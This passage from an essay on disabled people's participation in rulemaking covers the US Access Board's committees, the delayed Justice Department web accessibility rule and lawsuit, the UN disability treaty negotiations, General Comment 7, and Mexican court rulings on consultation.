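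The Board adopted most of the committee's recommendations in the proposal it published in November 1999. It received more than 2,500 comments, almost three-quarters of them from individuals, mainly disabled people, and about 140 people spoke at two hearings. People of short stature wrote about controls they couldn't reach, and the 2004 guidelines lowered the maximum height for a sideways reach from 54 inches to 48. The guidelines also kept the compromise on the domes, but when the Transportation Department adopted them in 2006, it put the domes back on curb ramps at the facilities it regulates. In July 1996, Vice President Al Gore had given the committee an award for improving government, but the Justice Department didn't adopt the guidelines until 2010.

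The Board used negotiated rulemaking for playgrounds. In this procedure, the agency sits on the committee and normally commits to proposing whatever text the members agree on. An ordinary advisory committee of 27 members had already spent most of a year on recreation without settling the questions about play equipment and surfaces. A new committee of 17 met seven times, starting in March 1996, and reported at a Board meeting on 9 July 1997, where the Board approved the proposed rule. After public comment, the final version came out in October 2000.

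Supporters of negotiated rulemaking expected it to save time and prevent lawsuits. Cary Coglianese, a scholar of regulation, tested both claims in *Assessing Consensus* (1997). Federal agencies had finished only 35 negotiated rules by then. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had issued 12 of them, enough for a rough comparison with its other rules. The negotiated rules took close to three years on average, about as long as the ordinary ones. Opponents challenged six of the 12 (50 percent) in court, compared with 26 percent of the EPA's significant rules in general.

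Philip Harter, a lawyer who had helped design the procedure, answered in *Assessing the Assessors* (2000). He argued that a few rules the agency had put aside for its own reasons distorted the average, and that most of the lawsuits were minor or ended in settlements. Coglianese replied that ordinary rules also have slow cases and trivial lawsuits, so it was unfair to discount them only for negotiated rules. That seems right, but 12 rules are too few to settle much, especially since the agency chose which ones to negotiate. Jody Freeman and Laura Langbein defended the procedure on other grounds in *Regulatory Negotiation and the Legitimacy Benefit* (2000). They used interviews with participants in eight negotiated and six ordinary EPA rulemakings, and found that the negotiators thought better of both the process and the result.

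The Board's experience supports Coglianese on speed. Its other negotiating committee, on trails, picnic areas and similar outdoor places, had 26 members and took a little over two years to reach agreement, in September 1999. The Board did not publish a proposed rule until 2007 or a final one until 2013, and the final rule covers only federal land. Negotiation can resolve a disagreement among the negotiators, but it has no effect on a budget office or an agency with other priorities.

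### Whose comments change a rule

Anyone can comment on a proposed rule, but trade associations pay people to read the proposals, and most individuals don't know the proposals exist. In *A Bias Towards Business?* (2006), Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee measured how comments affected about thirty rules that four agencies in the labor and transportation departments issued between 1994 and 2001. Coders recorded whether each of the nearly 1,700 comments called for more regulation or less, and whether the final rule had moved in that direction from the proposal. Businesses and their associations sent more than half the comments. The final rules tended to move the way business commenters wanted, more so when businesses sent a larger share of the comments, while other commenters had no measurable influence.

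Marissa Martino Golden's earlier study, *Interest Groups in the Rule-Making Process* (1998), reached a different conclusion after examining 11 rules at three agencies. Businesses dominated the comments on most of the rules, but she found no undue business influence on the results, partly because the agencies changed little in response to anyone. Golden's sample is small. The Yackees' is larger, but it consists of rules that drew little public attention, and their count of which way each rule moved gives trivial and large changes equal weight. Agencies may also propose more than they expect to keep, so that they have something to concede. The Yackees' finding is still the best available warning that an equal right to comment doesn't bring equal influence.

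Disability rules differ from those in the Yackees' sample because disabled people have sometimes sent most of the comments. It is unclear how much this helps them. Someone who cannot use a cash machine can describe the barrier to officials, but a manufacturer can supply the cost of redesigning the machine, and the agency has to defend its cost estimates to the budget office.

Comments may also come too late. In *Rulemaking in the Shade*, Wendy Wagner, Katherine Barnes and Lisa Peters (2011) went through the files on 90 EPA rules about toxic air pollution and found that, before the agency published its proposals, industry had on average about 170 times as many informal contacts with it as public interest groups had. If much of the bargaining happens before the public sees a draft, a seat on a committee at that stage is probably worth more than a comment later. The Board's committees gave disability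 groups such seats. But no law requires the Board to set up a committee for every rule, and the last one on its list finished in 2015.

### Thirty years of work on sidewalks

The Board first proposed rules for sidewalks and street crossings in December 1992. Highway officials and engineers objected, and the Board left sidewalks out when it finished its other rules for state and local governments in 1998. It then tried to win over the highway industry with videos, a checklist and a design guide. In October 1999 it set up a 31-member committee that included transportation bodies and advocates for disabled people and pedestrians. The committee met five times in less than a year and delivered its recommendations in January 2001.

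More than 22 years then passed before the Board issued the final guidelines. It published a draft in 2002, revised it in 2005 to help estimate the costs, and made a formal proposal in 2011. It had meanwhile decided that paths shared by cyclists and walkers needed their own rules. It added these to the proposal in 2013, which meant another round of comment. In 2017 it stopped work because of President Trump's order on cutting regulation. President Biden rescinded the order in January 2021, and the Board published the guidelines on 8 August 2023.

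Cities had duties toward disabled pedestrians throughout this period. In *Barden v. City of Sacramento* (2002), a federal appeals court held that maintaining sidewalks is a public service under the Act, so a city must make them accessible. But after such a ruling, each city still has to work out the details itself or dispute them in later lawsuits.

Adoption has been partial. The General Services Administration, which manages federal property, adopted the guidelines in July 2024 for the federal sites it covers. The Transportation Department followed in December 2024, but only for transit stops. The street corners most people use fall under the Justice Department, which was not on the Board's list of adoptions as of January 2026. The sidewalk committee finished its work in 15 months, but it had no power to make the Board complete the guidelines or, through the Board, to make the Justice Department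 act on them.

### Rules that stopped in 2025

Four of the Board's other projects stopped in 2025, after President Trump ordered agencies to find ten existing rules to repeal for each new one.

- Self-service machines, such as checkout and check-in kiosks. A blind customer can't use a touchscreen that has no speech output. The Board had about 80 comments on a first notice from 2022 and had sent a draft rule to the budget office. It withdrew the draft in January 2025.
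- Charging stations for electric vehicles. The Board had proposed a rule in September 2024 and received about 140 comments.
- Rail cars. The existing rules date from 1991. A committee had met from 2013 to 2015, and more than 200 comments had come in since.
- Ferries, cruise ships and other passenger vessels. This project had been running since the mid-1990s and had used up two committees and several drafts. Only the final rule was missing.

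The Board made the last three projects "inactive". Its budget document dates this to 4 September 2025 in one place and to much earlier in the year in others. The Board must answer comments only when it issues a final rule, so it does not have to answer the people who commented while these projects stay inactive.

Apart from rules about its own procedures, the Access Board planned to continue with one project. In 2024 Congress had given it until May 2026 to write standards for changing tables that adults can use at airports seeking certain federal funds. The Board treated these standards as required by statute, which exempted them from the president's order. Even so, it expected to publish proposed standards no earlier than October 2026.

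### The web accessibility rule

Congress did not have websites in mind when it passed the Act in 1990. On 26 July 2010, the Act's twentieth anniversary, the Justice Department announced that it might write rules for them. The department's *Extension of Compliance Dates for Nondiscrimination on the Basis of Disability* (2026) recounts what followed. The department received about 400 comments, with no agreement on how long organizations should have to comply. In 2015 it split the project into one part for businesses and one for state and local governments. It asked for more views on the government part in 2016 and received about 200 comments, with proposals ranging from immediate compliance to a ten-year wait. In December 2017, under a new administration, it withdrew both parts to consider whether such rules were "necessary and appropriate".

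Disability groups kept asking the Justice Department for a rule on web accessibility. Kristen Clarke, who led the department's Civil Rights Division under President Biden, recalled a March 2022 letter from 181 disability and civil rights organizations urging it to finish one. The department proposed a new rule for state and local governments in August 2023, received about 345 comments, and published the final rule on 24 April 2024. The rule adopted WCAG 2.1, a set of technical guidelines that the World Wide Web Consortium, a private body, had published in 2018. The guidelines cover such things as text descriptions for images and forms that a person can fill in without a mouse. Governments of places with 50,000 people or more had two years to comply, and smaller ones had three.

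The comments changed this rule in at least one important way. The proposal had exempted some of the course material that public schools and universities put online, and the department removed those exemptions after considering the comments. It kept the deadlines it had proposed, although disabled people wanted less time and many governments wanted more.

The dates later changed. In April 2025 the White House budget office asked the public for ideas on deregulation. The Small Business Administration's Office of Advocacy, which represents small organizations inside the government, and groups representing universities both asked for the rule to be delayed. *Now There's a Lawsuit* (2026), a running account on a disability law website, follows the next steps. In September 2025 the Justice Department said it might propose changes to make the rule cheaper, which would have meant taking comments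 first. On 13 February 2026 it instead sent the budget office an "interim final rule", which takes effect at once and lets the agency collect comments afterwards.

The text was secret while the budget office reviewed it. Anyone could ask for a video meeting with the office, and many disabled people and advocates did, arguing against changes they hadn't seen. On 7 April the office finished its review and canceled the remaining meetings. The National Federation of the Blind had also written letters. Danielsen (2026) reports in *Federation Sues Government Agencies Over Delayed Web Accessibility Rules* that two of the Federation's senior people met Justice Department officials three times to try to dissuade them.

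The department published the interim rule on 20 April, four days before the deadline for larger governments. The rule moved that deadline to 26 April 2027 and the one for smaller governments to 26 April 2028. Comments were due by 22 June. The National Federation of the Blind's *Comments in response to the Interim Final Rule* (2026) is dated 30 April, ten days after the delay took effect.

Some of the officials' reasons deserve weight. The department said it had overestimated the staff, money and technology that governments would have. It had expected better tools to do much of the work, but generative AI could not yet reliably repair inaccessible material in bulk. School associations described districts that would have to hire people they couldn't afford. Other reasons were weaker. The department warned that foreign interests might pay for lawsuits against American towns. It also argued that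 governments lacked fair notice of what the rule required because the 2018 guidelines link to web pages that can change at any time, and it called this "the antithesis" of notice and comment. The consortium treats those pages as explanations, not requirements, and the department made this complaint in a rule that it issued without taking comment first.

The Department of Justice answered the objections it had received by letter. The Federation had pointed out that the rule was a compromise after 14 years of consideration. The department replied that the compromise was based on too low an estimate of the burden on governments, and that the time spent on the rule was irrelevant to whether they could meet the deadlines. It conceded that, because of the delay, some disabled people would have to ask for accessible copies of documents and wait for them. It also said schools needed more time because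 the exemptions for course material had been removed, the change commenters had won in 2024.

On 21 May 2026 the Federation sued in the federal court in Maryland. It also challenged the Department of Health and Human Services for delaying a parallel rule for hospitals and other organizations the department funds. The Administrative Procedure Act lets an agency skip prior comment only for "good cause", meaning that asking first would be impracticable, unnecessary or against the public interest. According to Jenkins and Vu (2026), two lawyers who summarized the complaint, the Federation's main arguments are that the agencies had no good cause, and that the Justice Department did not seriously consider the harm to disabled people and relied on information that wasn't new.

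The department's account gives some support to both claims. The universities and the Office of Advocacy wrote to the budget office in May 2025, 11 months before the deadline, which left time for at least a short comment period. The Office of Advocacy had already asked in 2023 for small governments to have four or five years to comply, before the department settled on three.

The complaint uses members' experiences as evidence of harm, much as witnesses did in Congress in 1988. According to Danielsen, Andrew Slater of Illinois could not complete the online form for unemployment benefits with his screen reader, and the staff he phoned kept recommending steps he couldn't use either. Jolean O'Connell of Kentucky could not sign a telehealth provider's online form. When she asked for another way to sign, the therapist refused to treat her. Some members asked why the Federation didn't rely on persuasion.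 Its president, Mark Riccobono, answered that letters can influence future decisions but can't undo a breach of the law, and that there was little time to sue.

The Act's general ban on discrimination still applies to government websites, so a disabled person can sue over one today. But without the technical standard in force, that person has to argue about what counts as an accessible website. The law firm Reed Smith noted in *DOJ extends digital accessibility compliance dates under Title II of the ADA* that the department had signaled another review of the requirements themselves, so further changes may follow. The National Council on Disability, whose staff wrote the first draft of the Act, warned of the "detrimental impact of regulatory delays" in *National Disability Policy* (2026), published in October, though the report's summary does not mention the web rule.

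The Justice Department's guidance page, *State and Local Governments* (2026), still gave the 2027 and 2028 dates at the end of July. According to *Title II Accessibility*, a guide for government lawyers, the lawsuit was pending on 10 November and the Federation had asked the judge to decide it without a trial. The Federation wants the court to restore the original deadlines. The new deadline for larger governments is 26 April 2027. If the judge rules after that, those governments will have had the full extra year even if the Federation wins.

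## How disabled people helped write a United Nations treaty, 2001 to 2006

Only governments can adopt a United Nations treaty, and other organizations usually have to lobby them from outside the meetings. But when governments negotiated the Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, disabled people's organizations spoke at the meetings and held 12 of the 40 seats on the group that wrote the first draft. Some of their members also sat on government delegations. The organizations had no vote on the final text, but they gained Article 4(3), which obliges governments to keep consulting them.

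Italy and Sweden had proposed a disability rights treaty in the 1980s, but many governments answered that existing human rights law was enough. In 1993 the UN adopted non-binding Standard Rules instead. The main international disability organizations called for a treaty again in 2000, yet Mexico's proposal to the General Assembly the following year took them by surprise. Janet Lord, a lawyer with one of the groups in the talks, the Landmine Survivors Network, described how unprepared the organizations were in her paper *NGO Participation in Human Rights Law and Process* (2003). Their only joint body at the UN was the International Disability Alliance, a loose federation of seven groups that had rarely worked with mainstream human rights organizations. Lord thought it far from clear that a coalition across all disabilities could form.

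On 19 December 2001 the UN General Assembly set up an Ad Hoc Committee to consider proposals for a treaty. The committee held eight sessions between the summer of 2002 and August 2006. The first ended without a decision to write a treaty. At the second, in June 2003, governments decided within a day to write one, then spent most of two weeks arguing about who should draft it.

### Access to the talks

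Shortly before the first session, the UN General Assembly asked the Secretary-General to make "reasonable efforts", within existing resources, to help disabled people take part (*Participation of persons with disabilities in the Ad Hoc Committee*, 2002). Guides, personal assistants and interpreters could enter the building, and the committee would meet in the rooms easiest to reach. It would also wait until the next scheduled meeting to discuss a newly distributed document, so that blind participants had time to convert it into a form they could read.

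The UN's *Decision on the modalities of the participation of accredited non-governmental organizations* followed on 2 August 2002. It allowed accredited organizations to attend any public meeting, speak if there was time, and hand out their papers. According to Lord, the organizations had feared much tighter rules because General Assembly committees had been less open to them than other UN bodies had.

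Being admitted only to public meetings still seriously limited the organizations, because governments do their real bargaining in "informals", normally held in small rooms without interpreters. Maria Veronica Reina, who had helped to coordinate the organizations' coalition, described in *How the International Disability Caucus worked during negotiations* (2008) how they gained access. First the committee moved the informals into the main hall, where the organizations could listen but not speak. In 2005, when informals took up most of the two sessions, the committee interrupted them to let the organizations speak. In 2006 their representatives could also observe the smaller "informal-informals" and sometimes spoke there, possibly, Reina thought, because the coordinators had made a mistake.

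Some disabled people took part in the negotiations through their governments. *Development and special atmosphere of the negotiations*, the charity Humanity & Inclusion's collection of participants' memories, gives several examples. Djikiné Hatouma Gakou joined Mali's delegation and attended every plenary session. Setia Adi Purwanta of Indonesia happened to be staying in a hotel near his country's mission in New York, got to know the diplomats and eventually discussed strategy with the ambassador. Silvia Quan, who had noticed that only states had "a voice and a vote", spent two years learning how the talks worked before she joined her country's delegation.

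Marianne Schulze, another participant, called the negotiation "a sheltered workshop within the United Nations", after the segregated workplaces that many disabled people were sent to. Many of the diplomats were in their early thirties and had never worked with outside organizations at the UN. Schulze remembered that they cooperated easily with disabled people during the sessions and went back to being competitive delegates afterwards.

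### The Working Group of 2004

The UN's *Decision adopted by the Ad Hoc Committee* (2003) settled the argument over who should write the draft. It created a Working Group of 27 governments, 12 non-governmental organizations and one national human rights institution. Non-governmental organizations, not the governments, would choose the 12, which were to be "especially organizations of persons with disabilities". They picked the seven members of the International Disability Alliance and five regional representatives. One of the regional representatives was the Jordan director of Lord's own network.

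The Working Group met in New York from 5 to 16 January 2004. The 12 organizations had arranged to meet in Madrid the month before to plan their strategy, according to the National Council on Disability's *UN Disability Convention*. The UN's *Report of the Working Group to the Ad Hoc Committee* (2004) names all the group's members, and the numbers match those in the decision. The human rights institution was South Africa's. At least one government sent a disabled expert, the law professor Theresia Degener, who represented Germany and later chaired the committee that monitors the treaty.

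The group's job was to narrow down the many proposals and set out alternatives where members disagreed. It adopted its report by consensus rather than by vote. Governments remained free to reopen everything afterwards, and said they would. As on the Access Board's committees, the seats were valuable mainly because they let the organizations take part early. At later sessions, the organizations had to persuade a government to take up each amendment.

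The decisions of 2002 and 2003 both ended by stating that the arrangements set no precedent for other committees of the General Assembly. Governments evidently considered the arrangements generous and did not want to be obliged to offer them elsewhere.

### How the Caucus reached common positions

The organizations coordinated their work through the International Disability Caucus. Reina dates its founding to the first session, while Luis Fernando Astorga, another activist, remembers it starting at the second. Reina says it had more than 70 members. The caucus's own list from January 2006 had 59 participants, including two still applying to join. Most were organizations of disabled people, but the list also included Save the Children, Handicap International and the World Union for Progressive Judaism. Other groups like these could join if they accepted that disabled people's organizations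 would lead.

For each round of talks, small online groups drafted comments on the treaty's articles. The whole Caucus then discussed the comments until it reached consensus, and a team of editors tidied the language and sent the text back for approval. The Caucus estimated that its members exchanged 1,200 electronic messages over the January 2006 draft alone. When an issue affected only one group of disabled people, that group's organization largely determined the position. Once the Caucus had agreed on something, members were supposed to support it in front of governments and argue about it only in private.

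Reina acknowledged that the Caucus never defined the principles it claimed to share, and that members understood them differently. Some groups had to struggle for acceptance. Members "sacrificed" points of view and put aside disagreements they could not resolve. She concluded that such a varied coalition could stay united only by tolerating ambiguity.

Participants often credit the Caucus with much of the treaty. Reina mentioned the "high incidence of civil society parameters in the final text" and attributed it mainly to unity. She was recalling a result she had worked hard for, and she gave no count of the provisions that came from the Caucus. The available numbers (seats, members, messages) measure its access and effort. Comparing its amendments with the adopted text is a better test of its influence, but an imperfect one, because governments sometimes asked for the same changes.

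### Article 4(3): the duty to consult

The Caucus got most of what it wanted on the duty to consult. The Working Group's draft already required governments to consult disabled people closely and involve them actively, but only for laws and policies that put the treaty into effect. By late 2005 the committee's chairman, Don MacKay of New Zealand, had produced a new text that extended the duty to "other decision-making processes concerning issues relating to persons with disabilities" and listed examples, including accessibility standards, health legislation and data collection.

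In January 2006 the Caucus asked for three changes to this paragraph. It wanted the text to mention disabled children, because it expected governments to consult only adults otherwise. It wanted the list of examples removed, because it thought consultation should happen in all areas. It also wanted governments to support disabled people's organizations, including with money. On 18 January six young disabled people addressed the committee on behalf of Save the Children, and consultation was one of the six issues they chose to raise.

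By August the working text mentioned children and no longer included the list, but it did not promise money. The International Disability Caucus (2006) proposed no further changes to the paragraph, and it went into the treaty in that form. The Caucus had wanted a separate clause in the article on political life giving disabled people "an appropriate leading role" on issues that concern them, but governments declined to add that as well.

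The chairman's text had required governments to consult disabled people "and" their representative organizations, but the adopted UN text also changed this to consulting disabled people "through" those organizations. A government therefore can't easily meet the duty by inviting a few disabled people it favors, but a disabled person who belongs to no organization has less to rely on. The list that was removed had included accessibility standards, so anyone who wants a say in a technical standard now has to show that it falls under the treaty's general wording.

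Those words cover far more than the duty in Section 508, which told one American agency to consult disability groups about one set of standards. But "closely consult" leaves a lot open:

- The treaty does not fix when consultation must begin, so a government could argue that showing organizations a finished draft is enough.
- It contains no test for whether an organization is representative, and no rule for what to do when organizations disagree.
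- Governments don't have to reach agreement with the organizations, and nothing in the paragraph expressly requires them to give reasons for rejecting advice.
- Nor does it provide a remedy if a government never consults anyone.

The word "shall" makes this a legal duty, but the paragraph by itself gives disabled people no vote or veto. In its 2018 General Comment 7, the Convention's expert committee tried to fill many of the gaps.

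### Article 12: legal capacity

The Caucus had to compromise on legal capacity, the ability to hold legal rights and use them, for example by signing a contract, marrying or refusing medical treatment. Many countries let a court take this power from a person with an intellectual disability or a mental illness and give it to a guardian, which lawyers call substitute decision-making. In supported decision-making, the person gets help to understand the choice and express a view, but keeps the right to decide.

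*Article 12 CRPD* (2018), a chapter in an Oxford commentary on the treaty, traces the negotiation. Earlier UN declarations had accepted guardianship and tried to add safeguards. The Working Group's 2004 draft recognized full legal capacity for disabled people but kept a procedure for exceptional cases. A Canadian proposal went further and would have let an independent authority appoint a "personal representative" for someone who could not use their legal capacity even with support. Many governments liked the proposal, but the International Disability Caucus rejected it in its *IDC response on article 9* (Article 12's number at the time), arguing that "personal representative" was only a politer name for a guardian.

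The argument over guardianship reached its critical point on 18 January 2006, the day the young people spoke. Rehabilitation International's *Daily summary of discussion at the seventh session* (2006) records three positions. MacKay's text allowed personal representatives as a last resort, with regular review by a tribunal. Canada now proposed text that encouraged supported decision-making and neither banned nor endorsed substitute decision-making. The Caucus wanted to end guardianship but said it could accept a text that was silent on it.

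The Caucus's speaker had explained that support could range from zero to 100 percent. MacKay asked how 100 percent support differed from guardianship if the person took no part in the decision. Many governments thought that if such cases existed, it was better to write down the safeguards than to leave the matter open. The Caucus replied that a person who needed 100 percent support could later need 99 percent and then 98. It said guardianship didn't allow for this change, but MacKay wasn't sure that was true.

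I think MacKay had the better of this exchange, since a person in a coma can't express a choice however much help they get.

 

But the Caucus had good reason to distrust safeguards. Mental Disability Rights International, a campaigning group, described an institution whose director automatically became the legal guardian of every child admitted. When the group tried to sue over the conditions there, it needed the director's permission. A man with an intellectual disability, speaking for the Caucus and for Inclusion International, told the committee that he had been abused and had no redress because the law did not recognize him as a person.

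People with Disability Australia disagreed in front of the governments, arguing that guardianship should be kept as a last resort. Otherwise, it said, people who could not consent to medical treatment might go untreated, and relatives do not always protect them. The organization was on the Caucus's list of participants that month, so the rule of public unity was not as firm as Reina remembered.

In August the Caucus tried to make the safeguards apply only to "support in" using legal capacity, and to remove a requirement that measures last "for the shortest time possible". It feared that the existing wording would let guardianship back in. Governments accepted neither change, but they dropped the personal representative and agreed that disabled people "enjoy legal capacity on an equal basis with others". At the last session, a footnote appeared that nobody had discussed. It would have limited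 "legal capacity" in Arabic, Chinese and Russian to the capacity to hold rights, not to act on them. The footnote was removed after heated negotiations.

The adopted article neither explicitly permits nor explicitly forbids substitute decision-making. Amita Dhanda, who took part in the talks, compared the key paragraph to a periscope in which each person could see what they wanted. Eight countries, including Canada, declared when they ratified the treaty that they understood the article to allow substitute decision-making or guardianship. In 2014 the expert committee concluded that it does not. The Caucus had given up an explicit ban, but it had also kept explicit permission out of the treaty. If the treaty had included that permission, the committee could hardly have reached its conclusion.

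### Who was missing

*Article 12 CRPD* identifies people with dementia as perhaps the main group affected by the legal capacity article in industrialized countries, yet they seem to have had little presence in the talks. Some activists who had been through psychiatric treatment felt that the Caucus's strategy left out their views. Lord later questioned how well the organizations represented people from poorer countries and more moderate users of psychiatric services.

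The organizers had tried to include more people from developing countries. A UN voluntary fund could pay for them to take part. Before the second session, the Landmine Survivors Network and Disabled Peoples' International trained activists from every region, and many more disabled people came than the year before. In October 2003 about 50 activists from the Middle East met in Jordan to work out what they wanted from the treaty. Handicap International's *Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities* describes the charity's own help with translation and coordination. Leaders from poorer countries also worked together in the South Project, which pushed for the article on international cooperation. These efforts clearly widened attendance, but those who came to New York did not necessarily have influence over the text, which delegates were negotiating in English.

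People with intellectual disabilities were represented through Inclusion International, which they shared with their families. The 2002 access measures dealt specifically with physical, visual and hearing disabilities and did not mention plain language. The old tension with parents also came up. The Council of Canadians with Disabilities (2006) reported that Inclusion International and a Canadian association wanted the preamble to recognize the role of families, which some other organizations found difficult. The Caucus's compromise described disabled people as living "interdependently with others, including family members", and offered families support only where appropriate.

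### Monitoring and the expert committee

Since the treaty left so much open, a lot depended on who would interpret it. The Caucus wanted disabled people to control the interpretation, but governments agreed to much less. The table compares the Caucus's January 2006 proposals with the treaty.

| Subject | What the Caucus proposed | What the treaty provides |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring within each country | An independent body with a majority of disabled members | Disabled people and their organizations must "participate fully" in monitoring, with no guaranteed majority (Article 33(3)) |
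| Nominations to the expert committee | Governments choose from names put forward by disabled people's organizations | Governments choose, and are "invited to give due consideration" to Article 4(3) (Article 34(3)) |
| Shortlist | A joint panel of governments and the Caucus draws it up | None |
| Members of the expert committee | All disabled | Governments elect them, and "participation of experts with disabilities" is one of several considerations (Article 34(4)) |

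The UN's *Article 34 Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities* set the committee's initial size at 12 experts, rising to 18 after 60 more ratifications. Members serve in a personal capacity, so even a disabled member does not formally represent disabled people's organizations. By August 2006 the Caucus had stopped asking for an all-disabled committee and was instead asking for the election criteria to mention disabled people, because the draft referred only to "disability expertise". The Caucus succeeded, but governments could still lawfully elect a committee with no disabled members, as long as they had considered including them.

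The General Assembly adopted the Convention on 13 December 2006, and it came into force on 3 May 2008. By November 2026, 193 states and the European Union had joined. The United States signed in July 2009, but in December 2012 the Senate fell short of the two-thirds majority needed to ratify it. A Senate committee approved the treaty again in 2014, but the full Senate did not vote on it again. American disability organizations therefore can't hold their government to Article 4(3) when, for example, the Justice Department delays a web accessibility rule without consulting them.

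## What the treaty duty requires, and whether it is kept, 2008 to 2026

Governments that joined the Convention promised to "closely consult" disabled people, but the treaty left most of the details open. The Convention's expert committee supplied many of them in 2018 in General Comment 7, which sets a higher standard for governments than American disability groups have won from the Access Board or the Justice Department. But the committee can't enforce it, so its effect depends on national courts. Mexico's Supreme Court struck down statutes because legislators had not consulted disabled people, until a newly elected court began to retreat from that position in 2025. British judges do not apply the treaty duty, so disabled people there have had to rely on an older, much narrower rule about fair consultation.

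### General Comment 7 as a specification

A general comment is a treaty committee's published reading of the treaty it monitors. Courts and governments treat it as authoritative, but it is not binding; the legal duty here comes from Article 4(3) of the treaty. In its comment, the UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities used "should" in most of the paragraphs addressed to governments, even when describing what it considered a legal obligation.

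| Subject | What the committee asks for | Paragraphs | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Consultation is a mandatory step before the approval of any law, regulation or policy, and starts early enough to affect the final text | 15 | A minimum period |
| Scope | Anything that may directly or indirectly affect disabled people's rights, including general laws and the public budget | 18 to 20 | Who settles a dispute about scope |
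| Weight | Priority for the views of disabled people's organizations on issues directly related to disabled people | 23 | What to do when the organizations disagree |
| Reasons | An explicit explanation, in an understandable format, of how officials considered those views | 23 | A deadline |
| Seats | Places on standing committees and task forces, with a right to nominate the people who fill them | 53 | The number of seats, and whether they carry votes |
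| Money | Direct and lasting core funding, with the organizations free to choose their own agenda | 61 | The amount |
| Enforcement | Independent monitoring, a right for the organizations to sue, and effective remedies | 65, 66 | Everything that needs national legislation |

The duty to consult disabled people covers a very wide range of issues. The committee names accessibility requirements among the issues that directly affect them, which in effect restores an example that governments had deleted during the treaty talks. It gives constitutional law, electoral rights and education policy as examples of issues that affect them indirectly. If a government thinks a measure has nothing to do with disabled people, the committee expects it to prove that the measure would have no "disproportionate effect" on them. Normally, a group that complains it was not consulted has to show that the law required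 consultation. Reversing this burden helps small organizations, which can seldom work out in advance how a tax bill or planning law will affect their members.

Almost any law affects disabled people in some way, so a government that took the comment literally would have to consult on most of its program, and disabled people's organizations would have to respond. The committee acknowledged that these organizations often depend on volunteers, and asked governments to set realistic timelines and to fund travel and other costs. It also wrote that the right to participate applies immediately and is "not subject to any form of budgetary restriction". This rules out a common excuse for not consulting, but the organizations still need staff to read all the drafts.

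The requirement to give reasons resembles the American duty to respond to significant comments, except that the explanation must go to the organizations themselves, in a form they can understand. The right to nominate members is stronger than anything in the Access Board's statute, under which the president chooses the disabled members. In one paragraph the committee extended the duty to "partnerships, delegated power and citizen control", the top three rungs of Arnstein's ladder. The committee was more modest in the rest of the comment, where it asked officials to seek agreement sincerely but gave disabled people's organizations no veto and no guaranteed majority on any body.

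The committee called for some of the funding commitments that the International Disability Caucus had failed to get into the treaty. It said governments should pay organizations directly instead of through intermediaries, support their running costs as well as individual projects, and give priority to groups that mainly campaign for rights. An organization that depends on state grants may hesitate to criticize the state. The committee therefore asked governments to respect the organizations' autonomy "despite the funding received" and to let them raise money elsewhere, including abroad. Respect for their autonomy depends entirely on the government's restraint, so the freedom to raise money elsewhere probably matters more.

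The comment is most specific about remedies, and the ones it lists do not appear in Article 4(3). A court or other authority could suspend a procedure, send it back to an earlier stage, delay a decision until proper consultation has taken place, or quash all or part of the decision.

### Who counts as a representative organization

The committee recognized only organizations that disabled people run themselves. It excluded charities and service providers because their interests may conflict with those of the people they serve. The organizations it recognized included umbrella coalitions, groups for a single impairment, self-advocacy networks, and organizations of disabled women and of disabled children.

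Families were the difficult case, because a parents' association may be the only organized voice of people with severe intellectual disabilities but may also put the parents' wishes first. The committee included organizations of relatives where disabled people want their support, and said relatives should help disabled people "take full control of their own lives".

Autistic people objected to this approach while the comment was still a draft. The UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities had received 38 written submissions and held public meetings in Geneva. Its *Summary record (partial) of the 397th meeting* (2018) includes a speech by Mr. Kofmel of Autistic Minority International, who disputed the draft's claim that the treaty negotiations had been a model of participation. He said no autistic person had taken part in them. He also said that autistic people mostly organize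 informally, through social media, and so would not meet the proposed definition. Their groups, he said, could not gain the global reach needed to join the International Disability Alliance, which had helped the committee organize its consultation. He argued that organizations of non-autistic parents represent the interests of families, and sometimes hire a few autistic staff who have to accept the parents' policies.

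Mr. Langvad, who chaired the drafting group, replied that the latest version already dealt with most of the speakers' points and that he had a word limit. The final text does meet some of Kofmel's objections. It counts "loosely and/or locally formed" networks as self-advocacy organizations, tells governments not to require groups to register before taking part in broad consultations, and lists autistic people among those whom governments must involve. But it kept the family organizations and a preference for "only one or two" umbrella organizations at each level of government, though these may not block others from taking part. A single coalition is convenient for officials, who want a clear point of contact, but less useful to groups it has not admitted.

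### Mexico: laws struck down for lack of consultation

Mexico ratified the Convention in 2008. Its Supreme Court, the Suprema Corte de Justicia de la Nación (SCJN), can strike down a statute that conflicts with the constitution or with a human rights treaty Mexico has joined, so it can test a state law directly against Article 4(3). SCJN's *Informe de la Audiencia Pública en materia de discapacidad* (2026), a report on the court's public hearing about disability, lists who may bring such a case, mainly a third of the members of a legislature, the federal prosecutor's office and the public human rights commissions. Disabled people's organizations cannot bring one themselves and have to persuade a commission to do it, although General Comment 7 recommends that they should be able to sue.

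In April 2020, in a case about a San Luis Potosí law on people with Down's syndrome, the court set eleven requirements for a valid consultation: it must be prior, public, open, regular, close, active, informed, meaningful, transparent, effective and accessible. If a legislature had skipped the consultation, that alone was enough for the court to strike down the provisions, however good they were. In a Guerrero case published in the Periódico Oficial del Estado de Guerrero (2025), the justices checked on their own initiative whether a consultation had taken place.

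Voiding a law at once can leave a gap, so when SCJN (2022) struck down a reform of three articles of Coahuila's civil code, it postponed the ruling's effect for 12 months. During that time the state congress could consult disabled people and pass the articles again. General Comment 7 suggests delaying a new rule until officials have consulted, whereas in Coahuila the rule stayed in force while the congress made up for the consultation it had missed.

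State congresses could pass the court's test, but they had to plan ahead. In a ruling on changes to Jalisco's electoral code, published in the Diario Oficial de la Federación (2024), the court held that the state's consultations with disabled people and with Indigenous communities had met its standards, given the circumstances of the case.

### The objection that this voids helpful laws

A constitutional reform in 2024 put the whole court up for election. Voters chose nine justices, three of whom had sat on the old court, and the nine took office on 1 September 2025. They still followed the old approach in SCJN's *Acción de inconstitucionalidad 147/2024* (2026), decided on 22 September 2025, which invalidated a provision of Guerrero's disability law but delayed the effect by 12 months.

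On 7 October they took up a case from Michoacán. The state's human rights commission had challenged a reform of its own governing law, which regulated its visits to places of confinement, including psychiatric hospitals. One of its complaints was that nobody had consulted people with psychosocial disabilities. Justice Lenia Batres proposed rejecting this complaint. She argued in her draft that a law's validity could not depend solely on whether a consultation had taken place, and that the court should ask whether the law's content harmed disabled people's substantive rights. She also suggested that a commission should bring such a case only if disabled people had asked for it.

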